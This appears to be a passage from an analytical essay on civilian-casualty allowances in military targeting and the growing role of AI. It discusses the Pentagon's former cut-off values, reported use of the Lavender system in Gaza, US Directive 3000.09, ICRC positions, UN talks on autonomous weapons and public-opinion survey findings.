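If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, the strike commander had to get approval from the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president, depending on the case. Gersten says he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15, and that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, and having to wake a general may discourage officers from making weaker requests. But if Austin never refused, the extra approval added little beyond the trouble of asking.

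The cut-off determines who approves an attack but not whether the attack is proportionate, because it takes no account of what the attack would gain. If the cut-off is five, an attack that will probably kill four civilians to destroy one empty lorry needs no higher approval, although the harm may well be excessive. An attack that will probably kill six to stop a chemical strike on a city does need approval, although it is almost certainly proportionate. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Defense Daily that a cut-off of zero "far exceeds" what the law requires, since an attack can be lawful even when civilians are nearly certain to die. He thinks the policy backfired by giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

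Gersten says the number was also used to settle arguments with lawyers. If the value was six and there were four people near the target, the general could attack with no further argument from the lawyers. A commander who used the cut-off this way was treating it as permission, and could skip the comparison of harm and advantage that the law requires. *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* (Graham, 2018) rejects the claim that the cut-off is a war crime, because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a particular state of mind for a conviction. That argument is about criminal guilt, and a commander can fail to weigh an attack properly without being a criminal.

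### Why the Pentagon dropped it

An attack gets the least scrutiny under this system when its forecast of civilian deaths is mistakenly low, because the forecast stays below the cut-off. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike didn't know so many people were inside and would have refused if he had. If the forecast was zero, a stricter cut-off would not have required approval from anyone more senior.

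A cut-off can also hide a small risk of a very bad result. If planners compare the cut-off with the average number of deaths they expect, a 4 per cent chance of killing ten people counts as 0.4 deaths, which is below a cut-off of one.

The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the invasion of Iraq and later investigated air strikes for the UN, also saw little purpose in it, because he didn't trust the forecasts. He says his team in 2003 relied on old census figures, and that in more than 20 years the Pentagon had not reconciled its forecasts with the actual deaths. The Pentagon replied that it isn't practical to measure how well one estimating tool works when so many other things affect civilian casualties, but Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties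 for the Joint Staff, strongly disagrees.

Others wanted to keep a number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argues that having one forces commanders to discuss how many deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, says civilian harm falls when the number is low. He may be right, but forces may also choose low numbers for less intense campaigns, which would kill fewer civilians anyway.

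Garlasco thought a broader programme of training, investigation and learning from mistakes had replaced the cut-off. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the programme had since lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

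### Lavender and the allowances in Gaza

Published accounts of Israeli targeting in Gaza describe a similar allowance, combined with software that estimated who was a militant. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct, and the army then allowed officers to rely widely on the list.

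The 10 per cent error rate is the share of marked people who were not militants, because the sample was drawn from people the system had marked. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true figure could be higher. One source said the developers had defined "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have missed some of the mistakes.

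One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, checking 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work, compared with 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each.

Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders, it allowed more than 100. In December 2024 the New York Times reported similar figures after examining military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian casualties, though they could sometimes risk up to five. An order on 8 October limited the total number of civilians officers could endanger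 to 500 a day, but the military removed this limit two days later. In November it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the press in 2024 that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In response to the New York Times, it acknowledged changing its rules after 7 October but said its forces had followed the law. The allowance is therefore better established than the role of the software. Two separate investigations put the allowance at about 20, and one of them drew on military records. The error rate and the 20-second reviews depend mainly on unnamed sources in one article.

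### What Gaza says about the division

If these accounts are right, people set the allowance, a machine supplied the likelihoods, and a person approved the strikes. That division resembles the one DeWees and colleagues propose, but the human contribution did not make the system more restrained. The military raised the allowance to 20 civilians on the first day of the war, and that limit would have applied even if the software had identified every militant correctly. Anyone who considers every permitted strike worth making would be valuing a civilian's life at no more than a twentieth of a junior militant's death.

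The forecasts of civilian deaths also had a flaw that the allowance couldn't correct. According to +972, the army reduced a house's pre-war number of residents by the share of the neighbourhood's people it thought had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five. But families tend to leave together, so the house is more likely to hold ten people or none than five.

The sources said other software alerted officers when a marked man arrived home. His presence was evidence that his family might still be there. The army needed to estimate how many people were in the house given that he was at home, but it used an average for the whole neighbourhood. If an extended family of 30 lived in the house, the army would have counted 15 people and approved the strike under an allowance of 20, when the likely number was closer to 30.

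Choosing the score above which a person counted as a militant was also a value judgement, as is choosing the threshold for any label such as "hostile". DeWees and colleagues include no separate step for this choice, and an organisation could easily leave it to the technical staff.

The reports can't show how many people died because of the software. The higher allowance, the choice of weapons and the density of Gaza's population would all have raised the death toll, and no one has published a comparison with analysts working by hand under the same rules. The army also set a ceiling for each strike, whereas DeWees and colleagues want a utility function that can be traced to a particular commander, so this was not a full trial of their proposal.

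### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Less is known about AI in more recent wars. Software is widely reported to have helped select targets in Iran, though officials have not documented this in any detail. The United States is known to have struck the school in Minab, but it has not been established that AI chose the target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the Pentagon also used AI-powered systems in its operation in Venezuela. These accounts don't give the share of targets that came from software or how often people rejected its suggestions. The Pentagon says its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report.

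Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026 that AI has cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. There is less evidence about weapons that need no approval. WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a large scale.

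Armed forces may not know the answers themselves. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the same commission that the US military has limited ability to find out whether AI contributes to wrongful attacks on civilians. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. An investigator could easily find a commander's −100 in a log, but might not be able to find out why the system gave a particular probability.

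### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive defines its categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

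The directive allows autonomous weapons, though many need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who sets the −100 before the flight and chooses where the uncrewed aircraft will search could probably meet this requirement, even if she never learns who is standing beside the missile.

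Software that only recommends targets is largely outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. If the directive were also extended to recommendations, a system like the one described in Gaza could need the same kind of approval as an autonomous drone.

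In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline passed in early September, but Military Times was still citing the 2023 version on 16 September. That version seems to remain in force, unless the Pentagon has revised it without telling the public.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. A commander who enters a penalty for civilian deaths needs a steerable system. The memorandum also seeks to stop suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge, which could prevent an update from changing the pre-set values unnoticed. But its passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and the civil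 liberties of Americans, and doesn't mention lethal force.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. According to the Bloomberg report, the new text envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be level 6 or higher on the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used. The text also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that their use would need clear ethical guidelines, which it doesn't supply. The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That reply describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict what the doctrine says about the future.

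Congress may turn some of the directive's wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, but this wording would still leave it unclear what counts as appropriate.

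The Pentagon also has guidelines for responsible AI, which it doesn't always follow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, so drift in its probabilities might go unnoticed. Some of the projects were in early stages, and ten can't represent all 300. But the office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

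### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The ICRC takes the stricter position that the law of war places its duties on people, who can't transfer them to a machine. Software may inform a commander's judgement about whether a target is lawful or the expected harm excessive, but she has to make that judgement herself. This rules out letting a machine decide that an attack is proportionate, and it is consistent with the objection that the proportionality rule is not a formula.

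In November 2026 the ICRC again urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians. The pilot's missile battery would qualify as a target only when no civilians were nearby. Under these limits, an autonomous aircraft would seldom need a pre-set value for civilian deaths, because it would not be used where such deaths were expected.

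No treaty yet imposes such limits. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, seven countries proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

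The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. The group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, so even a binding agreement might leave out software that recommends targets to a person.

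The table sets out what each text reserves for people. The British and NATO wording comes from The Cove, an Australian Army website.

| Text | Alternatives and outcomes | Probabilities | Values | The individual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Not reserved | Not reserved | Not reserved by name | "Appropriate" human judgment, possibly before launch |
| British policy | Not reserved | Not reserved | Not reserved by name | "Context-appropriate human involvement" |
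| NATO principles | Not reserved | Not reserved | Not reserved by name | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| ICRC position | People must look for less harmful options | Software may inform people | People judge whether harm is excessive | People, with strict limits on autonomous weapons |
| UN mandate, November 2026 | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed |

Apart from the ICRC's position, these texts focus on human involvement in using the weapon. A force could comply with them even if software chose which options a commander saw, estimated who was in the building, and applied a trade-off that no one had written down.

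### What the public will accept

The public also distinguishes between kinds of delegation. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey covered six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either supported a human decision, acted with a human in the loop, or acted autonomously.

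Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people didn't distinguish much between most of the other uses. The researchers describe public opinion as "conditionally permissive".

The strongest predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less likely to support fully autonomous lethal force, but this belief was not broadly related to their views on military AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that some of these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity.

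The survey had no question about who should set the values. An uncrewed aircraft that attacks according to a commander's utility function would probably fall into the least popular category, even though a person chose every number in the function. A system like the one reported in Gaza, where a person approved each target, would fall into one of the more popular categories. The survey took place a month before the strike on the school in Minab, so it can't show whether reports of AI-assisted targeting in Iran have changed people's minds.
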